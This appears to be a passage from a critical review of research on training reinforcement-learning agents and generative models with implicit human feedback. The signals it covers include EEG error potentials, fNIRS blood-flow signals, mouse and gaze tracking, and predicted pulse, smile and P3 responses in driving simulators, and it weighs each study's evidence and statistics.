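Transfer between Catch and Maze worked well, and the right moves in Catch are easy to identify, so researchers could calibrate a decoder on a simple game and use it in a harder one. But in all three games a small object moves in steps on a grid, and the same decoder could have much more difficulty with a robot whose mistakes unfold gradually.

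With the auxiliary reward, agents learned Maze 2.25 times as fast as agents without brain responses. The method needed about 506 responses, 75.56% fewer than the 2,070 needed with full access, which reduces the watching time from 52 minutes to 13. Its agents also learned faster than those with full access, perhaps because the model of the observer corrects some of the wrong labels that agents with full access receive.

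It isn't clear how much of the speed-up came from the brain signals. The recorded games already favoured moves that led to wins, and the comparison agent learned without those games. Even if the decoder had labelled every move as correct, the method would have taught the agent to imitate the games, which might also have helped. Training another agent on the same games with shuffled labels would show how much the brain signals added.

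Xu and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one in which a network learned directly from the same labels. Their method did better for both people they tested, and removing either $t(s)$ or the fading weight slowed learning. This is decent evidence that how a system handles noisy labels matters, though two people is a small sample.

### Brain responses against button presses

Xu and colleagues also argue that ErrPs are better than explicit feedback. They had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watch an agent in a maze and press one key when it made a right move and another when it made a wrong one. The agent made the right move 80% of the time.

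| Time between moves | Right moves labelled correctly | Wrong moves labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 74% | 53% |
| 1 second | 70% | 53% |
| 0.5 seconds | 56% | 22% |

These figures leave out workers who responded to fewer than half of the moves. At 1.5 seconds, the pace of the EEG experiments, the workers did about as well as the brain decoders on correct moves (74% versus 70%) but clearly worse on incorrect ones (53% versus 73%).

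The comparison puts buttons at a disadvantage. Anonymous workers at home probably paid less attention than people wearing electrodes in a laboratory. The workers also had to press a key after every move, although pressing one only for mistakes would have required far fewer presses. The figures also appear to count a missing press as a failure, but an agent can ignore a move that nobody rated. It can't ignore a misread brain response in the same way, because it can't detect the decoder's error.

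Xu and colleagues also claim an advantage in speed, but their data do not clearly support it. At the 1.5-second pace, workers who pressed a key took about 0.4 seconds for right moves and 0.5 seconds for wrong ones, while the decoder used 0.8 seconds of EEG per move. A better test would have the same people rate the same games by key press and by EEG. The workers' complaints about the effort are more convincing. Comfort ratings fell from 5.4 out of 7 at the slowest pace to 3.9 at the fastest, and most workers wanted at least 1.5 seconds per move.

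### Keeping brain responses out of the reward

In *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019) used brain responses to help an agent explore, but not as part of its reward. The agent, a simulated robot, had to drive around obstacles to a goal 17 to 19 steps away. It gained 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for a collision and lost 1 for every other step. Agents trained with only this reward hardly ever reached the goal by chance, so they failed to learn the task.

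Seven people each spent 20 minutes calibrating a decoder and later watched the robot for 25 minutes as it learned from their responses. A small network used the resulting 1,000 labels to predict which actions the person would consider right. The robot then trained without the person, following the network's predictions in 80% of episodes at first and in none by the halfway point.

The decoder's mistakes could lead this robot to explore the wrong places, but they could not change its goal. The approach worked for the five people whose decoders were right 60% to 67% of the time. It failed for two people whose decoders were right 56% and 57% of the time. The limit was similar with simulated feedback, where 60% accuracy was enough and 55% was too low.

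Rad and colleagues' theory would predict slow learning at 57% rather than failure, because $J$ is still slightly positive. But the theory allows unlimited training, while Akinola and colleagues had only 1,000 labels per person. A system can get more from so few labels by asking only about actions the agent is unsure of. A follow-up, *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning* (2020), used this approach to teach a robot to reach around an obstacle in three dimensions.

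### Robot arms that learned from replayed responses

Researchers at Korea University have tried ErrPs on harder tasks. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, trained a simulated arm with seven joints to reach an object among obstacles and carry it to a goal. (This is Suzie Kim, not the Kim whose robot learned gestures.) The task's own reward was sparse, covering only success and collisions. To this they added a reward based on the decoder's estimate $p$ of the probability of an error:

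$$r = r_{\text{env}} + w\,(0.5 - p)$$

An action with $p = 0.3$ earns $0.2w$, and one with $p = 0.7$ loses the same amount. An uncertain decoder, which gives $p$ near 0.5, therefore has little effect. The table shows results for different weights $w$, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

| Weight of the brain responses | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.5 |
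| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.9 |

The EEG came from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a different robot, and nobody watched this arm while it learned. The group's earlier study, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used the same dataset and states explicitly that the responses were replayed. Suzie Kim's master's thesis on that experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), describes the procedure as simulating a stream of human feedback.

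A replayed brain response to another robot contains information about this arm only if the software pairs recordings of responses to errors with the arm's bad movements, which requires it to already tell good movements from bad. None of the three texts explains how the software matched recordings to movements. If it did pair error recordings with bad movements, the arm was learning from a hand-written rule with realistic noise added. Otherwise, the brain responses were unrelated to the arm's movements, and any improvement must have had another cause.

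Kim, Shin and Jang tried five weights, picked 0.3 because it did best, and then used it for all 12 people. The best of five noisy results tends to look better than it really is, so 0.37 is probably an overestimate. The results also vary widely, with standard deviations of about 0.4. With that much variation, each weight would need roughly 60 independent runs for the difference between 0.22 and 0.37 to be twice its standard error, and the paper does not report how many runs each average includes.

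Their second experiment is somewhat more convincing. At a weight of 0.3, agents learned faster than with sparse reward for nearly all of the 12 people, with five runs for each. But each person's decoder was trained on data from the other 11. The 12 results are therefore not independent, because any two decoders shared most of their training data.

The drop to 0.14 at the highest weight fits the idea that too much noisy feedback can outweigh the task's own reward. Kim, Shin and Jang report that this weight also led to the fewest collisions, and suggest that strong brain feedback makes a robot more careful, but an arm that rarely gets near the object would also hit fewer obstacles. The number of collisions varied so much (a standard deviation of about 15) that the difference may be due to chance.

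The effect was much larger in the earlier study, where an arm had to pick up a can and put it down somewhere else. By the last third of training, it succeeded 39% of the time with replayed brain responses, 54% with a detailed reward that researchers had written by hand, and never with sparse reward. However, the best weight was 0.7, while in the later study any weight above 0.3 made performance worse. Anyone using the method for a new task would have to find the weight again, which takes many training runs and a reliable way to measure success.

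The earlier study also says that the arm learned paths that match people's unspoken preferences, such as keeping a safe distance from obstacles. Its data can't show this, because the 12 people never saw the arm's paths. The researchers measured how close the arm stayed to a path they had defined themselves.

Together, the two studies suggest that a simulated arm can benefit from frequent feedback with the error rates of a real ErrP decoder, provided that the feedback is related to the arm's movements. They do not show that a person could teach the arm by watching it. The obstacle task took 250,000 training steps. At 1.5 seconds per step, the pace both Xu's and Akinola's groups used, someone would have to watch for 104 hours.

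## Reading satisfaction in different people: blood-flow, EEG and gaze studies

The robot that learned gestures, Zander's cursor and Akinola's simulated robot all relied on decoders fitted to each person. A single decoder that works for everyone would be far more practical for a product. A decoder that used blood-flow signals to judge an agent's performance did no better than guessing on people it had not been trained on. Studies of EEG and of mouse and eye movements report better figures, but they do not clearly test new people.

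### Why a decoder fails on new people

Recordings differ between people for reasons unrelated to what they think of an agent. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the forehead and measures how much comes back, which depends on how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Tufts fNIRS Mental Workload Dataset & Benchmark* that hair, skin, skull and brain structure all affect this signal. The signal also changes between sessions with the same person, because the sensor never sits in quite the same place, and within a session when the person's head moves.

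EEG signals also differ between people. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding*, list skull thickness, the brain's resting rhythms and the mental strategy a person uses for a task as sources of this variation. They cite a network that identified which of 40 people a recording came from 63% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. Some people's faces are also more expressive than others', a bad mood can look like disapproval of the agent, and a decoder may have to allow for how each face looks at rest.

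Some of these differences are easier to correct than others. Suppose, for example, that a decoder trained on Ana treats any signal above 12 as a sign of a bad action.

| Person | Signal after good actions | Signal after bad actions | Result with Ana's threshold | Result after subtracting each person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 14 | Right | Right |
| Ben | 15 | 19 | Everything looks bad | Right |
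| Chloe | 14 | 10 | Always wrong | Always wrong |

Ben's signal is the same as Ana's but 5 points higher. Software can correct for this difference without knowing which actions he liked, as long as he has seen a similar mix of good and bad actions. If the agent improves until he sees only good actions, his average falls to 15, and random variation will push about half of his responses above it. Chloe's signal moves in the opposite direction, so the decoder needs labelled examples from her.

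Pooling everyone's recordings and splitting them at random can hide a decoder's poor accuracy on new people, because each person appears in both the training and the test data. The survey by Li and colleagues describes EEG models whose accuracy fell from over 95% to about 60% when they were tested on new people. The largest drops may come from medical diagnosis, where each person has a single label and a network can memorise who is ill. That shortcut doesn't work for a satisfaction decoder, because the same person likes some outputs and dislikes others. But recordings made seconds apart resemble each other, so a random split can still make the test too easy.

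### How large the gap is

Mäkelä and Ruotsalo (2026), in *fNIRSAtlas*, compared ten decoders on 23 fNIRS tasks with 375 participants in total. The best decoder for new people averaged 57.8% accuracy, and the best one trained and tested on the same person averaged 64.9%. This gap varies a lot between tasks.

| Task | Guessing | New people | Same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapping fingers of the left or right hand | 50% | 83% | 84% |
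| Mental arithmetic or rest | 50% | 70% | 84% |
| Four arm and hand movements | 25% | 49% | 72% |
| Four levels of memory load | 25% | 35% | 29% |
| Four types of emotion, perceived | 25% | 27% | 35% |
| Four types of emotion, imagined | 25% | 27% | 25% |

The emotion tasks probably come closest to decoding satisfaction, because the decoder had to separate positive from negative emotions as well as strong from weak ones. The decoder hardly beat guessing on new people.

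In two of these tasks, decoders did better on new people than on people they had been trained on. For imagined emotions, both results are so close to guessing that the difference means little. The difference is larger for memory load, where each participant contributed only 16 stretches of recording, very little to train on. Huang and colleagues, who collected the memory-load recordings, found something similar when they separated only low from high load. A decoder trained on 64 other people was more accurate than decoders trained on a limited amount of the new person's own data. A general decoder is therefore possible when the mental state has a strong effect on blood flow and enough people have contributed data.

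In a preliminary check, Huang and colleagues found that decoders trained only on white participants worked somewhat better for white participants than for others.

### What calibration costs

Calibration takes time and requires labelled data. Each participant in Huang and colleagues' study provided 21 minutes of labelled recordings, and the researchers warn that the sensor can become uncomfortable after about an hour. If the sensor moves or the signal drifts, the user may have to calibrate again at the next session. Suzie Kim names calibration for each user as one reason systems that learn from error-related potentials are hard to use on a large scale.

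The labels are harder to get. They can come from a game with known rewards, as in EMPATHIC, or from asking people for their opinion, which is again explicit feedback.

A small amount of personal data does not always help. *Multimodal Pretraining for Generalizable EEG Representation Learning* (2026) tested a seizure detector on five patients. Calibrating it on 5% to 40% of a patient's recordings barely improved it, but using 60% raised its balanced accuracy from about 47% to 64%. Seizures take many forms, so a satisfaction decoder might need less personal data.

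Pretrained models, which learn general patterns from large collections of EEG, could also reduce the need for labels. In *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), most of them did better than chance, mainly on new people. But just five of the ten beat EEGConformer, an ordinary network trained for the task, when researchers trained only a new output layer for each task, and seven beat it when they adjusted each whole model.

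### NEURO-LOOP: decoding performance from blood flow

NEURO-LOOP, a project at Tufts University, aims to train agents with fNIRS signals. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) covers the first step, decoding how well an agent is doing. The researchers recorded 25 people aged 19 to 27 with a headband sensor and analysed data from 23 of them.

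The three tasks were moving a cube to a target with a simulated robot arm, landing a spacecraft between two flags (Lunar Lander), and flying a bird between pipes (Flappy Bird). In each task, participants either watched an agent or controlled it themselves, which made six conditions. Each person completed three or four conditions, for two to five minutes each.

When participants were only watching, the agent played well at first. It might then start to fail, and if it did, it kept failing until the end of the episode. In the milder kind of failure, the robot moved smoothly to the wrong place. In the worse kind, it jerked at random and dropped or threw the cube. In the two games, the software moved all the probability of the agent's best action to its least likely one, so probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three actions became 0, 0.2 and 0.8.

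The researchers labelled the agent's behaviour in three ways. The first separates good play from bad, and the second separates good, poor and worst-case play. The third is an error score, the average difference between the agent's action $a_t$ and the choices of ten near-optimal policies $\pi_k$. For the robot, the difference is a distance:

$$E(t) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \lVert \pi_k(s_t) - a_t \rVert$$

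In the games, it depends on the probability each policy assigned to the action. An action with a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 (−log 0.8) to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

None of these labels records what the participant thought. If someone didn't notice the lander drifting, or didn't care, their signal was still labelled "bad". When participants were playing, the signal could also reflect the effort of playing rather than a judgement of how the game was going.

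The decoders used six statistics, such as the mean and slope, for each of eight measurements in a window of about 5 to 7 seconds. Santaniello and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with precision, the share of alarms that are true:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

A decoder that catches 15 of 20 mistakes but raises 31 alarms in total has a sensitivity of 75%, a precision of 48% and an F1 score of 0.59.

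### New people, with and without calibration

The headline scores, 67% for two classes and 46% for three, are for people whose other recordings were in the training data. Scores for new people are much lower. The last column shows scores after the researchers fine-tuned the decoders on 20% of the new person's data.

| Condition | Classes | Known people | New people | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
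| Robot, watching | 2 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Robot, controlling | 2 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Lunar Lander, watching | 2 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Lunar Lander, playing | 2 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Flappy Bird, watching | 2 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Flappy Bird, playing | 2 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Average of all six | 2 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Average of all six | 3 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

Guessing would score 0.50 with two classes and 0.33 with three, so on average the decoders did no better than guessing on new people. Santaniello and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised the scores by 17% with two classes and 41% with three. These are relative gains, so the 41% refers to the rise from 0.29 to 0.41. For two classes, the averages in the table give a gain of only about 13%.

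After fine-tuning, the two-class decoders were still only slightly better than guessing. If a score of 0.55 means that a decoder is right about 55% of the time for both good and bad actions, an agent would need over 20 times as many repetitions as with the average EEG decoder in Xu's maze study.

Even these modest scores may be too high. Each window began only one or two seconds after the one before, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. Huang and colleagues insist that test data should come from a different period than training data. Santaniello and colleagues say they divided the data by percentage but don't mention separating it by period. If they divided the windows at random, the decoder could have scored well on test windows because it had trained on nearly identical ones.

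The results of the regressors, which predicted the error score, fit this suspicion. For known people, they explained about 80% of the score's variation, which is surprisingly high for a noisy signal from the forehead. For new people, the best result was 1%, on Lunar Lander, and it rose to 23% after fine-tuning on 30% of the person's data. Real differences between people could also produce this pattern.

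Boredom may have weakened the signal as well. Participants described watching Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird as "boring".

### A signal that arrives seconds late

Active brain tissue uses oxygen, and the body responds by sending more blood. According to Santaniello and colleagues, this takes about 5 to 7 seconds, while an error-related potential is over within about half a second. An agent that acts twice a second will take another 10 to 14 actions before blood flow responds to the first.

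Shifting the credit back by 6 seconds would not be enough, because the responses to neighbouring actions overlap and the sensor measures their sum. If an agent alternates between right and wrong moves every half second, the sum hardly changes. NEURO-LOOP's software would remove the small variation that remains, because it filters out anything faster than one cycle every five seconds.

Each window took its label from the moment it ended, but with a delay of 6 seconds, a 6-second window mostly reflects what the person saw 6 to 12 seconds before that moment. The decoder could still work in this study because an agent that began to fail kept failing. The decoder was therefore detecting a bad stretch of play rather than a bad action.

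This makes fNIRS better suited to rewarding a whole attempt, such as loading a dishwasher, than each movement. It could perhaps also reward single actions if the robot is slow. For example, the robot arm that learned gestures from EEG made 60 movements in 12 minutes, which would leave about 12 seconds for each response.

### Training a robot with the recordings

No agent in the 2025 paper learns from the decoded brain signals. In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used recordings from 21 people who had watched or controlled the robot. They added the recorded movements to the experience from which a new simulated robot learned, and used the decoder's output to change either the reward, the estimated return $Q(s,a)$, or how often the robot learned from a movement again.

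Changing the estimated return helped most, changing how often the robot revisited a movement helped a little, and changing the reward made almost no difference. The comparison robot learned from the same recorded movements without the brain signals, so the movements alone can't explain the improvement. The gains also shrank when the researchers deliberately made the decoder less accurate. These two results are better evidence than the Korea University studies offer for their robot arms. The brain responses here were also to movements that people had actually seen or made.

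But the researchers trained the decoder on all available participants, so the robot did not learn from a new person. They trained it to predict labels that they had calculated themselves, so its output was a noisy copy of information they could have given the robot directly. They acknowledge that these labels may not match what participants thought, and leave the delay and real-time learning to future work.

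### EEG and satisfaction with generated images

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge images, since a person's opinion of a picture is harder to calculate than a robot arm's error. Ten people wore caps with 64 electrodes and judged 130 images each. For each image, they read the prompt for five seconds, saw the result for three, and pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". Many prompts were difficult for image generators, for instance because they specified an exact number of objects.

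The best decoder was LaBraM, a network pretrained on a large collection of EEG recordings. It classified 81% of the images correctly, compared with 78% for a support vector machine with hand-designed features and 70% for EEGNet, a small network without pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they tested the decoders on people outside the training data, and they report no separate score for new people. They write in the appendix that performance without calibration for each person "is still limited". The 81% is therefore best read as a result for people whose data was used in training.

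Zhang and colleagues checked that the decoder was not simply detecting the hand movement. Accuracy was highest between two and one seconds before the button press, and electrodes above the brain's movement areas contributed least. The decoder may also have been detecting eye movements, because someone counting ice cubes to find a mistake looks around the picture differently from someone who likes it at once. Iturrate and colleagues had checked their decoder for this problem, but Zhang and colleagues report no similar test.

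The task was easier than it would be in daily use because participants rated each image twice and the researchers discarded every image with inconsistent ratings. Real users will often be undecided. If they were undecided about one image in five, and the decoder could only guess in those cases, its accuracy would fall from 81% to 75%.

The researchers also used the button press to find the right two seconds of EEG, from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the press. A system that replaces the button would have no press to mark that window. This is especially a problem for the people Zhang and colleagues want to help, who can't easily speak or move, because some of them could not press a button even for calibration. All ten participants in the study were healthy.

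### Retries instead of learning

The complete system accepts or rejects each image based on the decoder's estimate of the probability of satisfaction. If the estimate is below 0.5, a second model identifies a likely problem in the image and rewrites the prompt, and the image generator produces a new image. This can happen up to five times. Five people judged the results.

| Image generator | Satisfied with first image | Satisfied with final image |
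|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3% | 28% |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 92% |
| Doubao Seedream 4.0 | 58% | 95% |

These are large improvements, but the study doesn't compare the system with one that retries without EEG. Zhang and colleagues argue that the steady rise in scores over several retries shows that the EEG guides the process. However, the EEG only indicates whether to try again. The rewriting model decides what to change, and it might have improved the images just as much without brain signals.

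A rough calculation suggests that both the decoder's filtering and the rewriting contributed. It assumes that rewriting had no effect, so each new image was as likely to satisfy as the first, and that the decoder was right 81% of the time for good and bad images alike. With GPT-4o, about 89% of the accepted images would then be satisfactory, close to the actual 92%, because the decoder would reject most of the bad ones. With Stable Diffusion XL, the same calculation gives 13%, less than half of the actual figure, so rewriting probably helped there.

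The system also doesn't learn, because the image generator's weights stay the same. A user who rejects six-fingered hands will have to reject them again whenever they reappear. The advantage is that a decoding mistake leads at most to a poor image or an unnecessary retry, and can't make the generator itself worse.

### Mouse movements and gaze as training data

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models, did use implicit feedback for training, and it needed only a mouse and a webcam. The dataset covers 59 online workers, who asked language models about topics from Wikipedia. In about half of the tasks, they saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred. A website recorded their mouse position and estimated gaze position about ten times a second.

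The gaze tracker needed calibration at the start of every session. Some people read steadily to the end, some kept going back, and some barely read the answers. On average, though, people spent more time on the answer they preferred and read more of it. Mouse position was a good substitute for gaze with long answers, because people had to move the mouse to the text to scroll.

The researchers trained a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person prefers.

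| Information used by the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | 55% |
| Selected features, without mouse | 61% |
| Selected features, without gaze | 63% |
| Selected features, with mouse and gaze | 64% |

The reported improvement from 55% to 64% is probably slightly overstated. Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the test data. Without this selection, accuracy was 61%. They also don't say whether they tested the model on workers it had not been trained on, so it is unclear how well it would work for a new user.

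They then used the predictions to train eight small language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce preferred answers and less likely to produce rejected ones. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from the text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points, and training on predictions that used the mouse but not gaze raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze made the reward model slightly more accurate but reduced the gain from training to 0.19, perhaps because webcam tracking is noisy.

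Training on the workers' stated preferences raised the score by only 0.11. This doesn't show that mouse movements are better than asking people, because the training methods also differed. The method used for the predictions gave more weight to the confident ones, while the stated preferences had no such weights and were used with a different version of DPO. The reward model had also learned from those stated preferences.

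The workers knew they would have to choose an answer, so they had a reason to read both. Ordinary users might skim, or leave the mouse over an answer while they are away from the screen. Reading time is ambiguous even for an attentive reader, because a confusing answer can take as long to read as an interesting one.

Even after calibration, Chang and colleagues' model needs the reader's movements as input, so people have to read the new answers in every round of training. A reward model that uses only text can score thousands of new answers without anyone reading them.

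## Driving agents rewarded by predicted bodily responses

Several driving experiments have trained agents without live observers. Researchers record people's bodily responses while they drive in a simulator and train a network to predict those responses from the view of the road. A learning agent then receives the predictions as part of its reward.

The people in these experiments react to their own driving rather than to an agent's, so the predictions estimate how tense, amused or surprised a human driver would be in the agent's place. The predictions are therefore less direct evidence about the agent's performance than the facial expressions of someone watching it.

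### A pulse that shrinks under stress

In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) measured the pulse in a fingertip with an optical sensor, which detects how much blood is in the skin. The blood volume rises and falls with every heartbeat, and the size of this change is the pulse amplitude. When a person is frightened, the sympathetic nervous system narrows the blood vessels in the skin and diverts blood to the muscles and vital organs, so the amplitude falls. In one recording, the amplitude began to fall before the driver hit a wall.

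The amplitude therefore reflects arousal, how activated a person is, whether pleasantly or not. *Non-contact imaging of peripheral hemodynamics during cognitive and psychological stressors* also found that the amplitude fell during stressful mental tasks.

The signal responds slowly, however. *The Effect of Tracheal Intubation-Induced Autonomic Response on Photoplethysmography* reports that its amplitude roughly halved when patients had a breathing tube inserted, but took about 12 heartbeats to reach its lowest point, or about 10 seconds at 72 beats a minute.

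The narrowing of blood vessels in the fingertip may be a poor measure of how much stress someone feels. *Patterns of Sympathetic Responses Induced by Different Stress Tasks* (Fechir, Schlereth and colleagues, 2008) compared seven tasks in 11 people. Heart rate and sweating rose with the tasks' average stress ratings, but the narrowing did not correlate significantly with them.

### Predicting the pulse from an image

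McDuff and Kapoor asked four licensed drivers to find the exit from a simulated maze of walls and ramps. Each drove for about 20 minutes, which produced about 100,000 images in total. The researchers scaled each person's pulse amplitude from 0 to 1 and trained an eight-layer network to predict it from the images. The network predicted low amplitude, meaning high stress, for views of nearby walls and tight turns.

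The numbers are less convincing than these examples. The main experiments used the network for the first driver, whose typical (root mean square) error was 0.19 on the last quarter of the recording. Random predictions had an error of 0.34, but that is an easy baseline to beat. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, their own variance was 1/12, and always predicting 0.5 would have had an error of

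$$\sqrt{0.34^2 - \tfrac{1}{12}} \approx 0.18$$

By this estimate, the networks for two of the four drivers clearly outperformed a constant prediction, but the first driver's network did not. McDuff and Kapoor report that agents learned similarly with the other drivers' networks as with the first driver's.

The body's slow response may be part of the problem. The researchers matched images and pulse by the computer's clock and describe no correction for this delay. An image of an open passage could therefore be labelled with the stress of a near miss several seconds earlier. The predictor gives the agent its reward immediately, but its predictions still reflect any delay in the recordings.

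### How much weight to give the pulse

The agent's reward is a weighted average of the task's reward $r$ and the predicted amplitude $\tilde{r}$:

$$\hat{r} = \lambda r + (1 - \lambda)\tilde{r}$$

In an invented example, driving fast beside a wall has a task reward of 1 and a predicted amplitude of 0.3, while driving slowly in the open has a task reward of 0.5 and a predicted amplitude of 0.8. Driving slowly gives the higher combined reward at $\lambda = 0.25$ (0.73 against 0.48), but driving fast does at $\lambda = 0.9$ (0.93 against 0.53).

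McDuff and Kapoor trained agents by Q-learning with a neural network on three tasks: driving fast, getting far from the start and reaching a goal. A collision gave a reward of −10 and ended the episode. In all three tasks, agents with both rewards learned faster than agents with only one. The best value of $\lambda$ varied between tasks, but middle values such as 0.25 worked well. When $\lambda$ was low, the car stayed safe by hardly moving.

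The researchers measured safety by how long episodes lasted before a collision. Agents with the pulse reward generally lasted longer than agents without it. In the distance task, episodes did not get longer with training, because the cars drove further but also faster.

In another experiment, the weight of the predicted pulse was $1/N$ in episode $N$, so it fell from 100% in the first episode to 1% in the hundredth. Episodes lasted longer than with a constant $\lambda$ of 0.25. This suggests that the pulse reward is most useful early on, when the agent knows little about driving.

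Part of the benefit could be unrelated to stress. Because the amplitude runs from 0 to 1, the agent normally gains reward at every step until it crashes. At $\lambda = 0.25$, an average prediction of 0.5 adds 0.375 points per step, whatever is on the screen. The maze decoders' false alarms had the opposite effect, penalizing the agent for every correct step. Replacing the predictions with a constant would show how much of the improvement comes from this bonus for surviving.

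The closest test in the paper replaced the predicted pulse with $1 - e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall. This value also lies between 0 and 1, yet the agent with the predicted pulse drove faster and lasted longer. This is fairly good evidence that the predictions were useful beyond the bonus. But if $d$ was in metres, the formula already gives 0.95 at 3 metres, so the agent would get little warning of a wall further away. A formula that rose more gradually might have worked as well as the predicted pulse.

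### Exploring with predicted smiles

A reward for staying calm gives an agent little reason to go anywhere new. Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, therefore based the reward on smiles instead, on the theory that positive feelings encourage curiosity. Five people explored a simulated maze for an average of 11 minutes each while a webcam filmed them. The program OpenFace, which EMPATHIC also used, estimated how much they were smiling, and a network learned to predict the smiling from the view of the maze.

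The smiles did not train the agent by reinforcement learning, although the paper calls them a reward. The researchers first trained a policy $f$ to imitate a human driver's steering. At each step, they added the predicted smile $h$ for each of five directions to the probability that the policy gave to that direction:

$$a = \arg\max_a\,[\,f(x,a) + 6\,h(x,a)\,]$$

Suppose the policy gives "straight on" a probability of 0.7 and "left" 0.2, while the predicted smiles are 0.3 and 0.4. Adding six times the predicted smile to each probability gives totals of 2.5 and 2.6, so the car turns left. With a weight of 6, a small difference in predicted smiles can override a strong preference in the policy.

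Each version of the car drove for 2,000 seconds at a fixed speed, restarting at a random place after every collision.

| Steering | Average time before a collision | Average area covered per drive | Area per second | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8 s | 108 m² | 14.2 m² | 230 |
| Imitation | 53 s | 727 m² | 13.8 m² | 38 |
| Imitation and predicted pulse | 88 s | 953 m² | 10.9 m² | 23 |
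| Imitation and predicted smiles | 80 s | 1,059 m² | 13.3 m² | 27 |

Zadok and colleagues emphasise that the car covered 46% more area per drive with predicted smiles as a reward than with imitation alone. But it covered slightly less area per second, so the whole gain came from driving longer before a crash. The drop in collisions from 38 to 27 is only about 1.4 times its standard error, assuming collisions are independent. The experiment gives some evidence that predicted smiles help a car avoid walls, but little evidence that they make it explore more.

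The researchers also used images from the drives to train networks for visual tasks, such as labelling walls and ground. On the labelling task, a network needed about half as many drives from the smile-guided car as from the imitating car to reach the same error. Because the smile-guided drives were about 50% longer, this amounted to roughly a quarter less driving time.

### Predicting a brain response to sudden braking

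Brain responses are much faster than changes in pulse, so they are easier to match to an event. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from people who drove in virtual reality behind a car that braked without warning. They excluded 12 of the 32 people they recruited because of motion sickness or a lack of engagement.

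They used the P3, a positive peak 300 to 500 milliseconds after an unexpected event. Unlike an error-related potential, it does not require anyone to make a mistake. They split the braking events into two equal groups, one with stronger responses and one with weaker ones. A small network learned to predict an event's group from a short sequence of images in which every pixel was labelled by type of object, such as car or road.

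The network was right 82% of the time. Zhuang and colleagues report in their supplement that they divided the data at random, so the same people's responses could appear in both training and test data. In recordings kept out of training, events the network classed as strong showed a clear average peak, and the others showed little or none.

The agent controlled only the accelerator and brake. Its reward included the predicted probability $p$ of a strong response as a penalty:

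$$r = -p + r_{\text{gap}} + r_{\text{collision}} + r_{\text{idle}}$$

The agent lost 100 points for a collision and 1 point for nearly stopping. The gap reward was highest when the agent drove 2 seconds behind the other car. The agent earned 1.5 points for a gap of 1.5 seconds and lost 2 points for a gap of 0.5 seconds. If all terms had equal weight, the brain response could change the reward by at most 1 point, so the agent would still have a strong reason to keep a sensible distance.

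Zhuang and colleagues trained each kind of agent five times and tested it in a different simulated town. The driving score, out of 100, combines the car's collisions and how much of the route it completed.

| Reward | Score with sudden braking | Score for a left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| With predicted choices between video clips | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| With predicted brain responses | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

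If the ± figures are standard deviations across the five runs, the improvement from 16 to 79 is about four times its standard error, which is good evidence that the extra reward helped with sudden braking. The other differences are too small to confirm with only five runs. The gap between 66 and 79 is only about 0.6 times its standard error, so the results do not show that brain responses work better than explicit feedback.

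It is also unclear how much the result depends on brain signals. The network may have learned only to recognise a car that is close and getting closer, in which case a hand-written penalty might have the same effect. McDuff and Kapoor did compare their pulse reward with one based on the distance to a wall.

EEG did not clearly save human time either. Three people took about 10 hours to provide the explicit feedback. The braking scenario alone required four EEG sessions of about 6 minutes from each participant, or 8 hours for the 20 people whose data the researchers kept, not counting the time to fit the caps.

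### Fear and delight can look alike

McDuff and Kapoor's agent earned more for a calm response, and Zhuang's lost points for a strong one. Both choices assume that a strong response means trouble. That assumption is reasonable in a maze or behind a braking car, but the measures do not separate good excitement from bad. In Fechir and colleagues' study, blood flow in the fingertip fell when people looked at either unpleasant or pleasant pictures, and neither response differed significantly from the response to neutral pictures.

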